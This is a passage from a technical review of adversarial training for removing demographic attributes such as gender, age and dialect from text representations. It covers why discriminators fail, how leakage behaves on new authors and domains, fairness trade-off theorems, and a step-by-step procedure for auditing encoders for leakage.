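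In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang and colleagues suggested weak discriminators as a cause of the leakage. However, the discriminator's simplicity cannot be the main cause in the tweet experiment, because the discriminator had the same architecture as the attacker and could represent any rule the attacker found.

### When the discriminator never catches up

The encoder's vectors change after every batch, so the discriminator's best weights keep changing too. If the discriminator never reaches them, its loss overstates how well the encoder hides the group, and the lower bound on mutual information computed from that loss becomes very loose.

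*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) points out that a text often has several clues to the group and that a discriminator does not need all of them. Suppose the words "Bae" and "Naw" each reveal a dialect. The discriminator learns to use "Bae", and the encoder learns to hide it. The discriminator then switches to "Naw", so the encoder hides that instead. Nothing now penalises the encoder for letting "Bae" back into the representation. The discriminator may be near chance through much of this cycle, but an attacker trained on any frozen version of the encoder can keep training until it finds whichever clue is there.

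According to the same paper, training the discriminator to convergence before each encoder step does not prevent the cycling. Doing so would at least make the problem visible, because a converged discriminator would score above chance whenever a clue returned. Elazar and Goldberg's program updated the discriminator and the encoder together.

*Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence, although its data were images. The main network predicted whether a tower of blocks would fall. A discriminator predicted a misleading visual cue, whether any block would topple if nothing were stacked on top of it. After 120 passes of adversarial training, the researchers froze the main network and continued to train the same discriminator. Its accuracy recovered to the level for a network trained with no removal.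 The encoder had kept the information accessible and had only changed how it represented it.

Adversarial training still helped with the task. On towers where the cue was misleading, accuracy rose from 66% to 88%. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the constant movement also made the cue hard for the task head to use. That may be good enough for someone who wants transfer to new data, but it does not protect privacy, because anyone who receives the vectors can train a new classifier on them for as long as they like.

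Moyer and colleagues found a similar result in tabular data when they retrained Xie's method on census records, copying the published architecture as closely as they could. The discriminator predicted gender badly during training, but a new attacker with three hidden layers reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the larger group. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie's team had reported. They attribute the high leakage to a discriminator that never reached its best response, but concede that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

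*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* reports a similar result with logistic regression, which is about the simplest attacker there is, so an unusually strong attacker cannot explain it. The correlation between predicted and actual attributes gradually fell during training, which the paper takes as a sign that the method was partly effective. But a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. The paper suggests limited discriminator capacity as one reason. Since such a simple attacker succeeded, it seems at least as likely that the discriminator had not caught up with the encoder.

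The scale of the numbers can also keep a capable discriminator from finding its best weights. Suppose every northern text has the value 1.001 and every southern text 0.999. A linear classifier that starts from zero and takes plain gradient steps of size 0.1 will label both regions the same way for about 40,000 steps, because it has to learn a very precise boundary from a tiny difference. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation first changes the values to 1 and −1, and the classifier can then separate the regions after one step.

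Gupta and colleagues found this effect in two adversarial methods that other researchers had reported as removing gender from census records almost perfectly. A classifier with the discriminator's architecture could not predict the group at all from the raw vectors, but it could after standard scaling. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the discriminator's inputs during training, hardly changed the results. The encoder may have adapted to the new discriminator.

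A developer can distinguish the two causes by freezing the encoder and continuing to train the discriminator. If its accuracy rises, it had not caught up with the encoder, but if it stays at chance while a different kind of attacker succeeds, it was too simple. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) recommends continued training before anyone claims that the information is gone. This test is necessary but not sufficient, because the linear discriminator in the example with two variances would stay at chance however long it trained on the frozen encoder.

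### Does the leakage carry over to new authors?

All the gender and age tweets came from 436 people, an average of about 390 each. If the same person's tweets appear in both the training and the test data, an attacker can learn to associate that person's writing habits with their label. It would then score well without learning anything general about how women or older people write.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* whether the leakage came only from clues specific to the original data. A phrase such as "as a mother" indicates gender almost anywhere, but the word "bling" might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews. In any finite dataset, some words will also correlate with gender or age by coincidence. Only clues that hold beyond the original data could lead a classifier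 to treat groups unequally once it is in use.

The researchers retrained the mention encoders on 148,000 of the original tweets and set aside 10,000 by authors who were not in the training data. They trained attackers on the original tweets, then tested them on the new authors and on several other collections, all balanced between the groups:

| Test texts | Age, no removal | Age, with discriminator | Gender, no removal | Gender, with discriminator |
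|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9%* | 53.5%* | 56.8%* | 53.7%* |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowdsourced Twitter data | – | – | 51.6%* | 50.7%* |
| Blogs | 50.6%* | 55.1%* | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

(Stars mark the results that the paper counts as significantly different from chance. They are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. The starred 50.7% comes from 6,400 tweets, where guessing alone would often produce a deviation of a full point.)

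Outside the original collection, most accuracies were close to 50%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. They also showed 28 people some of the tweets for which the attackers had identified the writer's gender most confidently. The ratings stayed near the middle of a nine-point scale and did not differ significantly between tweets by men and tweets by women. This fits the conclusion, although a classifier can use regularities that people don't notice.

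The clear exception is age in blogs, where the attacker reached 55.1% with the discriminator but only 50.6% without it. Adversarial training seems to have made the age signal more general there. The attackers also still reached 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender on new authors in the original collection. The retrained encoders leaked only about one point more on the development tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used. Most of the drop from the original 57.3% and 58.5% therefore came from retraining the encoders, possibly because they had less training data, rather than from the change of authors.

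The other collections are a weaker test of removal than they appear, because the attackers failed on most of them even when the encoder had no discriminator. Hotel reviews may differ so much from tweets that a rule learned on one is useless on the other. The encoder could still represent a reviewer's age in a way that an attacker trained on reviews would find, but Barrett and colleagues did not train such attackers. Their result is more relevant to fairness in a classifier trained on the original tweets than to privacy, because a determined attacker may have labelled texts from the right domain.

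They also did not retest race, where the original leakage was largest. The dialect tweets came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people, only about 21 each, so recognising individual authors was probably less useful. Accuracy also rose on tweets that were new to the encoder, but those tweets came from the same corpus, and neither study tested the race attackers on a different one.

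Barrett and colleagues object to how leakage was measured, because a test on held-out texts from one sample cannot establish leakage beyond that sample. They write that their results do not show whether the data are biased, whether other models trained on the data would be biased, or whether adversarial training is a good method. They also describe their findings as separate from Elazar and Goldberg's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove group information.

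### How to audit an encoder

The following procedure combines the precautions from these studies.

1. **Freeze the encoder and export the vectors that users will receive.** The attacker must test those exact vectors. In one version of their method, Öztürk and colleagues gave the discriminator vectors with random noise added but released the vectors without it. The discriminator's accuracy for gender was at most 51.8%, while an attacker on the released vectors reached at least 62.2%.

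2. **Train the same encoder without a discriminator.** This baseline shows how much leakage there was to remove and whether the attackers work at all. If they are at chance on the baseline too, as they were for hotel reviews, their failure on the protected encoder is no evidence of removal.

3. **Separate the authors.** Put each author's texts entirely into the training, validation or test set of the attacker. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) does this for online profiles, so that no user or self-description occurs in more than one set. The test authors should also be new to the encoder. He and colleagues give an extreme example of what can otherwise go wrong. After a linear removal method that equalises the groups' averages, a fully trained logistic regression will be at chance on the data used for the removal by construction, whatever happens on new data.

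4. **Train several types of attacker.** Include a linear model, the discriminator's own architecture, a larger neural network, a collection of decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training vectors. The choice can change the verdict. When Gupta and colleagues tested representations from Madras's method on census records, some led to nearly equal acceptance rates with logistic regression, but neural networks and decision trees made unequal decisions from them.

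5. **Give every attacker a fair chance.** Scale each number in the vector using the average and standard deviation of the attacker's training data, and give the groups equal weight in its loss. Öztürk and colleagues found that a deep network without these steps assigned every face to the same gender. Choose each attacker's settings on the validation authors, and train it until its validation loss stops falling.

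6. **Test new domains in two ways.** First apply the attackers from the original domain to texts from another, such as blogs or reviews. This shows whether the same clues carry over. Then train new attackers on labelled texts from the new domain, again with separate authors for testing. Someone with access to such texts could do the same.

7. **Run a control with shuffled labels.** Assign the group labels at random and repeat the audit. Accuracy should be close to chance on the test set, as it was in Barrett's experiments (49.5% to 50.3%). A clearly higher figure points to a fault in the procedure, such as the same text appearing in both the training and test sets.

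8. **Calculate confidence intervals by author.** Texts by one person are not independent. The 52.6% for gender on tweets by 100 authors came from 49,600 tweets. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.4 points and the leakage would be beyond doubt. But if the attacker's successes on two tweets by the same author had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would be about 3.1 points, and the result would be compatible with guessing. To allow for this, draw authors at random with replacement many times, recalculate the accuracy for each draw, and report the range that contains the middle 95%. Repeat the whole audit for encoders trained with different random seeds.

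9. **Report the strongest attacker beside the baseline.** Select it on the validation authors, because the highest of several noisy test scores will exceed chance even when there is no leakage. Öztürk and colleagues report the highest test score and allow for this by treating anything up to 52.5% as near chance for gender. Give the type of attacker, the number of authors and the confidence interval with the figure.

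## What happens when the group is correlated with the task?

In real data, the group label often predicts the task label. For example, most of the nurses in a set of biographies may be women, and one region's reviews may be more positive than another's. A discriminator can then predict gender from words that identify a nurse, so adversarial training pushes the encoder to hide those words even though they help predict occupation. Elazar and Goldberg's encoders leaked more dialect information when dialect and sentiment were correlated. According to later work, the discriminator may rely on features that are only correlated with the group, and even perfect removal lowers accuracy when the groups have different shares of positive labels.

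### Why a group classifier uses task features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, asked whether a classifier trained to predict the group uses only the features that belong to the group. They chose conditions that should make this easy:

1. The encoder is frozen, and each number in Z is either a group feature or a task feature, never a mixture.
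2. The group features alone let a linear classifier predict the group with 100% accuracy.
3. On the texts that are hardest for that classifier, the task features also separate the groups.

Their illustration has one feature for gender and one for profession. These numbers follow the same pattern:

| Biographies | Gender feature | Profession feature |
|---|---|---|
| 250 male surgeons | 2 | 2 |
| 250 female surgeons | −2 | 2 |
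| 250 male nurses | 2 | −2 |
| 250 female nurses | −2 | −2 |
| 1 male surgeon | 1 | 1 |
| 1 female nurse | −1 | −1 |

A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the closest texts. A classifier that predicts gender from the gender feature alone gets every text right, and the texts closest to its boundary are the last two in the table, each at a distance of 1. Those two also differ in profession, so giving profession a third as much weight as gender raises their distance to 1.26, and no other text is closer than that. The maximum-margin gender classifier therefore uses profession, even though it could classify every text correctly without it.

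The general proof works the same way. Tilting the boundary by a small angle reduces the contribution of the group features by an amount proportional to the angle squared, but adds a contribution from the task features proportional to the angle. For a small enough tilt, the hardest texts move away from the boundary, and the other texts are far enough from it that they can lose some distance without becoming the closest.

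The third condition concerns only the hardest texts. In the table, gender and profession are almost unrelated overall, but two biographies out of 1,002 are enough to tilt the boundary. The result also applies to classifiers trained with cross-entropy on separable data, but only in the limit, since they approach the maximum-margin solution as training continues indefinitely. More recent evidence suggests the problem is common in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

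### How removal goes wrong

The simplest use of a group classifier is iterative null-space projection, which removes the classifier's direction from every vector, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. Before any projection, a profession classifier that used only the profession feature would give most surgeons in the table a score of 2. After one projection, the same classifier gives most male surgeons 1.2 and most female surgeons 2.4, so its scores now depend on gender. A second projection reduces every vector to zero.

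Adversarial training can fail less visibly. Kumar and colleagues consider an encoder that adds a linear layer to the frozen features and compresses them into a single number. The desired encoder outputs the profession feature alone. Another possible encoder mixes in some gender, with a third of the weight it gives to profession:

| Biographies (250 each) | Profession only | With some gender |
|---|---|---|
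| Male surgeons | 2 | 2.53 |
| Female surgeons | 2 | 1.26 |
| Male nurses | −2 | −1.26 |
| Female nurses | −2 | −2.53 |

The task head identifies every profession correctly with either encoder, but the second gives it a larger margin, 1.26 instead of 1. With both encoders, a linear discriminator trained with cross-entropy guesses "male" for surgeons and "female" for nurses and is right about half the time, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer the first encoder. But a nonlinear attacker could recover almost everyone's gender from the size of the number the second encoder produces.

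Kumar and colleagues prove that such an encoder exists whenever their conditions also hold for the task classifier. Under further assumptions about the hardest texts, they show that it has a lower combined loss than the desired encoder, so training would move away from the correct solution. This second proof uses maximum-margin losses for both classifiers. With cross-entropy, the discriminator in the example would reach a loss of about 0.64 on the second encoder, compared with 0.69 on the first, and a large enough λ could push training back toward the first.

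A stronger correlation can also make the encoder lose task features. If 80% of surgeons are men and 80% of nurses are women, profession alone predicts gender with 80% accuracy. The discriminator can then still reach 80% when the encoder has removed every gender feature but kept profession. If a developer raises λ until accuracy falls to 50%, the encoder has to hide the profession. Some gender features may remain if the developer stops at 80%, because the same accuracy is possible with or without them.

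### Experiments with correlated labels

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three real datasets and a synthetic one. On the real datasets, they tried to remove negation words such as "never" from a model that detects contradictions between sentences, the writer's gender from one that detects mentions of other users in tweets, and the writer's dialect from one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. For each task they drew 10,000 texts and varied the share in which the task label and the attribute label agreed, where 50% means no correlation. They trained RoBERTa, a linear task head and a linear discriminator together for 20 passes over the data, tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2, and kept the one that removed the attribute best.

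The spuriousness score measures how much the task head relies on the attribute, which is different from leakage. A score of zero means no reliance. The test uses texts that break the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation word. If a classifier that ignores negation is 80% accurate on these texts and the tested classifier is 60% accurate, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

On contradictions, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. The discriminator's accuracy stopped falling when it reached about the share of texts whose group and task labels agreed, as expected from the argument. On both tweet tasks, the score was no better than after ordinary training, and no value of λ brought it to zero.

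The synthetic task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the attribute was sentence length. When 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training kept the score at zero, while adversarial training raised it, so the discriminator created the reliance it was supposed to prevent. Dropout reduced the problem.

The researchers also started with classifiers that did not use the attribute and then switched on the discriminator. On the contradiction task, the score rose after the switch. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic result because the classifier began training on correlated data at the same time, and ordinary training on such data gave even higher scores.

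Null-space projection did more damage. When applied to classifiers that did not use the attribute, it reduced accuracy on contradictions to 50% at every level of correlation above zero, and accuracy on the tweet tasks to below 60%. Retraining the task head after each projection helped, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when the task and attribute labels agreed in over 80% of texts.

The theory assumes a frozen encoder with cleanly separated features, followed by linear layers. It shows that a bad solution can be preferable, but not how much group information training will leave. In the experiments, all of RoBERTa's weights were trainable and the loss was cross-entropy, so the failures also occur outside the conditions of the proof. But the experiments do not confirm the proof's mechanism, because an unstable discriminator, or one that never caught up with the encoder, could also leave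 the attribute in place. The discriminator was also linear, and a nonlinear one might have detected more group information.

Removing group information can still delete task information when no group classifier is trained. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) compared formulas for calculating which directions to delete. As they made the task and the group more correlated, the usual formulas deleted more task information. The researchers' own formula protects the directions related to the task and gave better accuracy at high correlations. However, they proved that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whichever formula is used. All the formulas keep the same amount of information, so the advantage comes from how easily a classifier can use it.

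### The cost of equal acceptance rates

Even an encoder that removed all the group information and nothing else would limit accuracy on a task correlated with the group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels.

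The proof starts with one region. The number of people accepted minus the number who are suitable equals the wrong acceptances minus the wrong rejections. This difference cannot be larger than the total number of errors, so

error rate ≥ |share suitable − share accepted|

If 70% of northerners and 40% of southerners are suitable and the classifier accepts a share *r* of each, then

northern errors + southern errors ≥ |0.70 − *r*| + |*r* − 0.40| ≥ 0.30

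| Accepted in both regions | Minimum error, North | Minimum error, South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 55% | 15% | 15% | 30 points |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| 80% | 10% | 40% | 50 points |

No choice of *r* brings the sum below 30 points, so at least one region has an error rate of 15% or more. Better encoders, larger discriminators and more data do not change this limit, because the proof uses only the acceptance rates.

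Overall accuracy can be high even when the classifier makes many errors in one group. If southerners are 10% of applicants and the classifier accepts 70% in each region, its overall error rate can be as low as 3%, with all of the errors in the South.

Incomplete removal weakens the limit. If the acceptance rates differ by 10 points, the errors need only add up to 20 points. Edwards and Storkey's result relates the difference in acceptance rates to leakage. If the best possible attacker predicts the region with 56% accuracy, acceptance rates can differ by at most 12 points, so the errors must add up to at least 18. At 65% accuracy or above, the limit is zero.

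Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on census records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. Their discriminator received the last hidden layer of an income classifier:

| λ | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in positive predictions | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 0.1 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 11.6 |
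| 1 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the limit explains little of it. At λ = 5 the minimum error it implies is only 16.5 points, and the classifier already had 27.5 without a discriminator. Removing most of the parity gap added just two points of error. The next increase in λ added 6.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4, so it probably damaged the encoder in ways that parity did not require.

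The last column concerns a more encouraging theorem from the same paper. Group-invariant features bring the two error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. But if Z has the same distribution in both regions and one rule predicts every label correctly from Z, both regions must have the same share of positive labels. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee similar error rates when the labels are noise-free and the shares are 70% and 40%.

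### Why invariance can fail in a new domain

The same arithmetic applies to transfer. Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on northern reviews, 70% of which are positive, for use on southern reviews, 40% of which are positive. A perfect classifier for the North labels 70% of northern reviews positive. If the representation is group-invariant, the classifier must also label 70% of southern reviews positive, so at least 30% of its southern predictions are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariance with low training-domain error "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ between domains.

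Equal label shares do not guarantee success. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input number *x*. In the training domain, *x* lies between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −0.5. In the new domain, *x* lies between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1.5. Both domains have 50% positive labels, and the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" labels every point correctly in both.

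An encoder can make the domains indistinguishable by adding 1 to *x* in the training domain and subtracting 1 in the new one. Its output Z is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both. But positive texts lie above 0.5 in the training domain and below 0.5 in the new one, so the error rates of any classifier that uses Z add up to 100% across the two domains, and reducing the error in one raises it in the other.

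A different encoder, one that replaced *x* with 2 − *x* in the new domain, would have worked. Z would still run from 0 to 1, and positive texts would lie above 0.5 in both domains. With either encoder, the discriminator is at chance and the task head is perfect on the training data. Only labels from the new domain could show which encoder is right, but the method is designed for cases where there are none.

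Zhao and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the error in the new domain. The limit is the sum of the error in the training domain, the distance between the two distributions of Z, and the difference between the two correct labelling rules. The task head lowers the first term and the discriminator lowers the second. Neither controls the third, and the encoder can increase it while reducing the other two.

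They also trained classifiers with a gradient-reversal layer on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, in which the digits occur in different proportions. In four transfers from one collection to another, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. The different proportions could cause this pattern, but so could overfitting. In either case, a developer without labels for the new collection cannot tell when accuracy on it has peaked.

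*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that full invariance is too strict a requirement when the domains partly overlap. It gives examples in which ordinary training on the first domain does better than training for invariance.

### Equalized odds as an alternative

The 30-point limit applies only to classifiers that must accept northerners and southerners at the same rate. A perfect classifier would accept 70% of northerners and 40% of southerners and satisfy equalized odds. The limit is therefore an objection to demographic parity and to discriminators that receive only Z, but not to label-conditional discriminators, which aim at equalized odds.

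Equalized odds allows some leakage, because the correct labels alone help predict the region. Training the encoder to remove the information about region that the labels carry would make the classifier worse at its task.

Equalized odds can still reduce accuracy when the classifier is imperfect. If the classifier can accept 90% of suitable northerners and 10% of unsuitable ones, but only 80% and 20% in the South, it has to perform worse in the North, at rates it can also reach in the South. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shifts the burden of poor predictions to the decision maker, who can then collect better data on the group that is harder to predict.

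But supplying the task label does not answer Kumar's argument. Among the surgeons in the first table, one man has a weaker profession feature than everyone else, so a maximum-margin gender classifier trained only on surgeons still gives profession a third as much weight as gender, now with the opposite sign.

### When the task labels are biased

Equalized odds depends on accurate labels. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants in each region are suitable, but past recruiters marked 30 of the suitable southerners as unsuitable. The recorded suitability rates are then 70% in the North and 40% in the South, as in the earlier example.

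If the recruiters rejected people who wrote in dialect, a classifier can learn to reproduce their decisions. It makes no errors according to the records, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it accepts every suitable northerner and only 57% of suitable southerners. A classifier that accepted exactly the suitable people would accept 70% in each region and satisfy demographic parity. The 30-point limit still applies to it, but the "errors" in its record are the 30 southerners whom the recruiters wrongly rejected. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that demographic parity can still hold under some kinds of biased training data that cause serious violations of equalized odds.

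The outcome is different if the recruiters made their mistakes at random. The 40 southerners recorded as suitable are then a fair sample of the 70 who are, so the true-positive rate measured on them is about right. The false-positive rate is wrong, because half of the 60 southerners recorded as unsuitable are actually suitable. The truly perfect classifier would appear to have a false-positive rate of 50% in the South and zero in the North.

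Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from Hardt and colleagues, avoids this problem by requiring only equal true-positive rates. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier on the biased data that satisfies equal opportunity is also the best classifier on the true data. The labels must not be too noisy, and the unaffected group must be large enough. Equalized odds and demographic parity do not have this property under such broad conditions. An employer would therefore need to know how the labels went wrong before choosing what to give the discriminator.

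*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias, introduced by changing some positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative, harmed fairness much more than having too few examples of that group. Even when the label bias was weak, leaving the group out of the training data altogether gave fairer results than including it.

### When the task labels are missing

Employers usually learn whether an applicant was suitable only by hiring them. If a program fills in the missing labels with guesses, the measured true-positive rate can be wrong by a different factor in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this factor is the number of truly suitable people divided by the number recorded as suitable. Suppose the north and the south each have 60 suitable applicants, and an employer hires 30 from each, so both true-positive rates are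 50%. If the completed records list 60 suitable northerners but only 40 suitable southerners, the measured rates are 50% for the north and 75% for the south. A developer who equalised the measured rates would make the true rates unequal.

Pre-training usually has no task labels. *Impossibility results for fair representations* classifies equalized odds as a "ground-truth-dependent" criterion, so a developer cannot specify it as a goal before choosing a task. A discriminator that receives only Z pushes the encoder towards demographic parity for every later use, and the resulting loss of accuracy depends on the use. In the hospital data, coronary heart disease was 12 percentage points more common among men than among women. If a discriminator had removed gender completely, any diagnosis of the disease based only on the encoder's output would have had error rates for men and women that added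 up to at least 12 percentage points. For a disease that is equally common in both genders, removing gender would not impose this minimum error.

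## What removes more of the group information that remains?

Developers have tried two ways to reduce the remaining leakage. Some strengthen the adversarial training with more discriminators or different losses. Others leave the encoder unchanged and calculate which parts of its vectors to remove. The second approach gives clearer guarantees, but most of those guarantees cover only linear attackers.

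### Discriminators that have to differ

When Elazar and Goldberg trained several discriminators at once, the discriminators differed only in their random starting weights, so several could end up using the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty for this overlap. For a batch of texts, let H_i be the table of discriminator *i*'s hidden-layer outputs, with one row per text. The penalty is

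λ_diff × sum of ‖H_iᵀH_j‖² over all pairs of different discriminators

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. Suppose two discriminators have one hidden unit each, and both units output 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four texts. Multiplying the outputs text by text and adding the results gives 4, or 16 after squaring. If the second unit outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1 instead, the products cancel and the penalty is zero. It is also zero if a discriminator outputs nothing but zeros, and with a very large λ_diff the discriminators did stop learning properly.

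For the test on the tweets in two dialects, Han and colleagues kept the DeepMoji encoder frozen and trained two layers on top of it to predict sentiment. Dialect and sentiment were correlated in the training tweets (80% of one dialect's tweets were happy and 80% of the other's were sad) but not in the test tweets. The attacker was linear, and chance accuracy was 50%.

| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates | Attacker on Z | Attacker on the sentiment scores |
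|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three discriminators | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three discriminators with the penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Repeated null-space projection | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

Accuracy rose because relying on dialect causes errors on the balanced test tweets. The penalty made the decisions fairer and the results more consistent between runs. The output layer had mostly stopped using dialect information, but Z still contained it, so an attacker could identify the dialect from Z almost as easily as before.

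Han and colleagues attribute the remaining dialect information partly to the frozen encoder. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Z comes from the two trainable layers, which could have removed this information. The discriminators' learning rate was also only a tenth of the main network's, so they may have adapted too slowly to changes in that network.

### The Adversarial Scrubber and its theorem

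Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, fine-tuned all of BERT and placed a two-layer network, the scrubber, between it and the classifiers. They alternated updates and trained BERT and the scrubber with the negative-entropy loss described earlier. A second term penalised the probability of the true group. With only two groups, this term made the groups swap sides, as in the earlier flipped-label example, so they used it only on a dataset with three gender labels.

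They then trained an off-the-shelf neural network as the attacker. The figures before removal come from BERT fine-tuned without a discriminator:

| Task and group | Attacker accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 81.2% → 58.2% | 76.4% → 72.9% |
| Mention, gender | 68.5% → 50.8% | 89.7% → 89.8% |
| Mention, age | 60.1% → 54.7% | 89.3% → 89.2% |

This reduction is much larger than in the frozen-encoder experiment, but it applies only to the scrubber's output. On BERT's own vector, the attacker's F1 score was still 69.7 for dialect and 62.3 for gender. For age it was 62.4, higher than the 59.0 without a discriminator.

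The result for gender also varied with the data. In a separate experiment on 120,000 tweets labeled for both age and gender, the attacker's F1 for gender was 64.2 with a single gender discriminator, compared with 48.6 in the main experiment. Using discriminators for both attributes reduced the attacker's F1 to 54.4 for gender and 53.8 for age.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that training converges without leaking the group, under four conditions:

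1. The discriminator's loss is smooth and convex in its weights.
2. The scrubber's output has no group information at the start.
3. Training converges.
4. The discriminator predicts the group as well as the representation allows.

The argument is that the encoder keeps raising the discriminator's loss, so the final loss is at least as high as at the start, when the discriminator could only predict from the group shares. The final loss cannot be higher than that, because the discriminator can always return to predicting from the group shares. If even an optimal discriminator does no better than this, the representation contains no group information.

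A pre-trained BERT does not meet the second condition. The first and fourth are hard to meet together, since a linear discriminator has a convex loss but misses nonlinear clues, and adding hidden layers generally makes the loss non-convex. The proof also leaves out the task loss and assumes that the encoder ends up where the discriminator's loss is highest. The task gradient can prevent this, as it did in the earlier one-weight example when λ was small. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a real training run.

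### Every layer, without group labels

In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) use no group labels. They attach a small classifier, called a bias detector, to every layer of BERT or RoBERTa. Each detector predicts from its layer's vector, without being given the task label, whether the main model will classify the text correctly. They reason that if a detector succeeds, the main model is probably relying on a shortcut such as dialect. They count a text as biased if its detector score is high enough or if the main model misclassifies it. They then train a discriminator, behind a gradient-reversal layer at each level of the encoder, to separate biased texts from the rest.

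| Task and encoder | Task accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 77.1% → 76.6% | 24.3 → 13.7 points |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 77.9% → 76.3% | 26.1 → 12.6 |
| Occupation, BERT | 86.9% → 85.7% | 13.5 → 10.1 |
| Occupation, RoBERTa | 86.3% → 85.2% | 13.2 → 10.9 |

The groups were the two dialects in the sentiment task and women and men in the occupation task. Applying detection to every layer helped. Without it, the gap for sentiment was 14.5 points with BERT and 16.2 with RoBERTa.

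The study reports no attacker accuracy for dialect or gender, so it is evidence of fairer decisions but not of lower leakage. The detectors also may not be finding shortcuts. On the sentiment task with BERT, they were right at least 79% of the time before adversarial training and at least 76% afterwards. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors work. But the main model classified about 77% of the test texts correctly, so a detector that always predicted that the main model was right would be almost as accurate.

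### Deleting gender words from CVs

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared adversarial training with editing the text. Deleting names, pronouns and titles reduced gender leakage but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was the encoder that leaked most after deletion.

They then trained networks on the frozen vectors to score applicants, with and without a gender discriminator behind a gradient-reversal layer. The training scores were deliberately biased by gender. Because the CVs are synthetic, unbiased scores also exist, and the researchers used them to identify the 100 best candidates. They counted how many of these each network placed in its own top 100. Averaged over the nine encoders, the results were:

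| Biographies | Training | Best candidates found | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Ordinary | 66.5% | 53.8 points |
| Unedited | Gradient reversal | 76.1% | 31.0 |
| Gender words deleted | Ordinary | 73.8% | 15.6 |
| Gender words deleted | Gradient reversal | 78.4% | 18.7 |

On unedited biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the gap for all nine encoders, but deleting the words narrowed it more for eight of them. After the words were deleted, adding gradient reversal narrowed the gap for five encoders and widened it for four. Judging from the percentages, the best 100 were 49 men and 51 women, so one person changes the gap by about two points, and the difference between the last two rows may be noise.

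Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement editing but not replace it. They did not train a new attacker after gradient reversal, so the remaining gender leakage is unknown.

### Protecting one vector but not another

In the race experiment on hospital notes, the Llama version that Liu and colleagues selected had little leakage left in the last token's vector. But a linear attacker given the average of all the prompt's token vectors still reached about 32%, roughly the same as without adversarial training and well above the 20% chance level.

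They then attached a two-layer discriminator to the average itself. Even on the saved version with the least leakage on validation data, a linear attacker scored 30.8%. They suggest that the average combines clues from many tokens, which may be more than the small added matrices could suppress.

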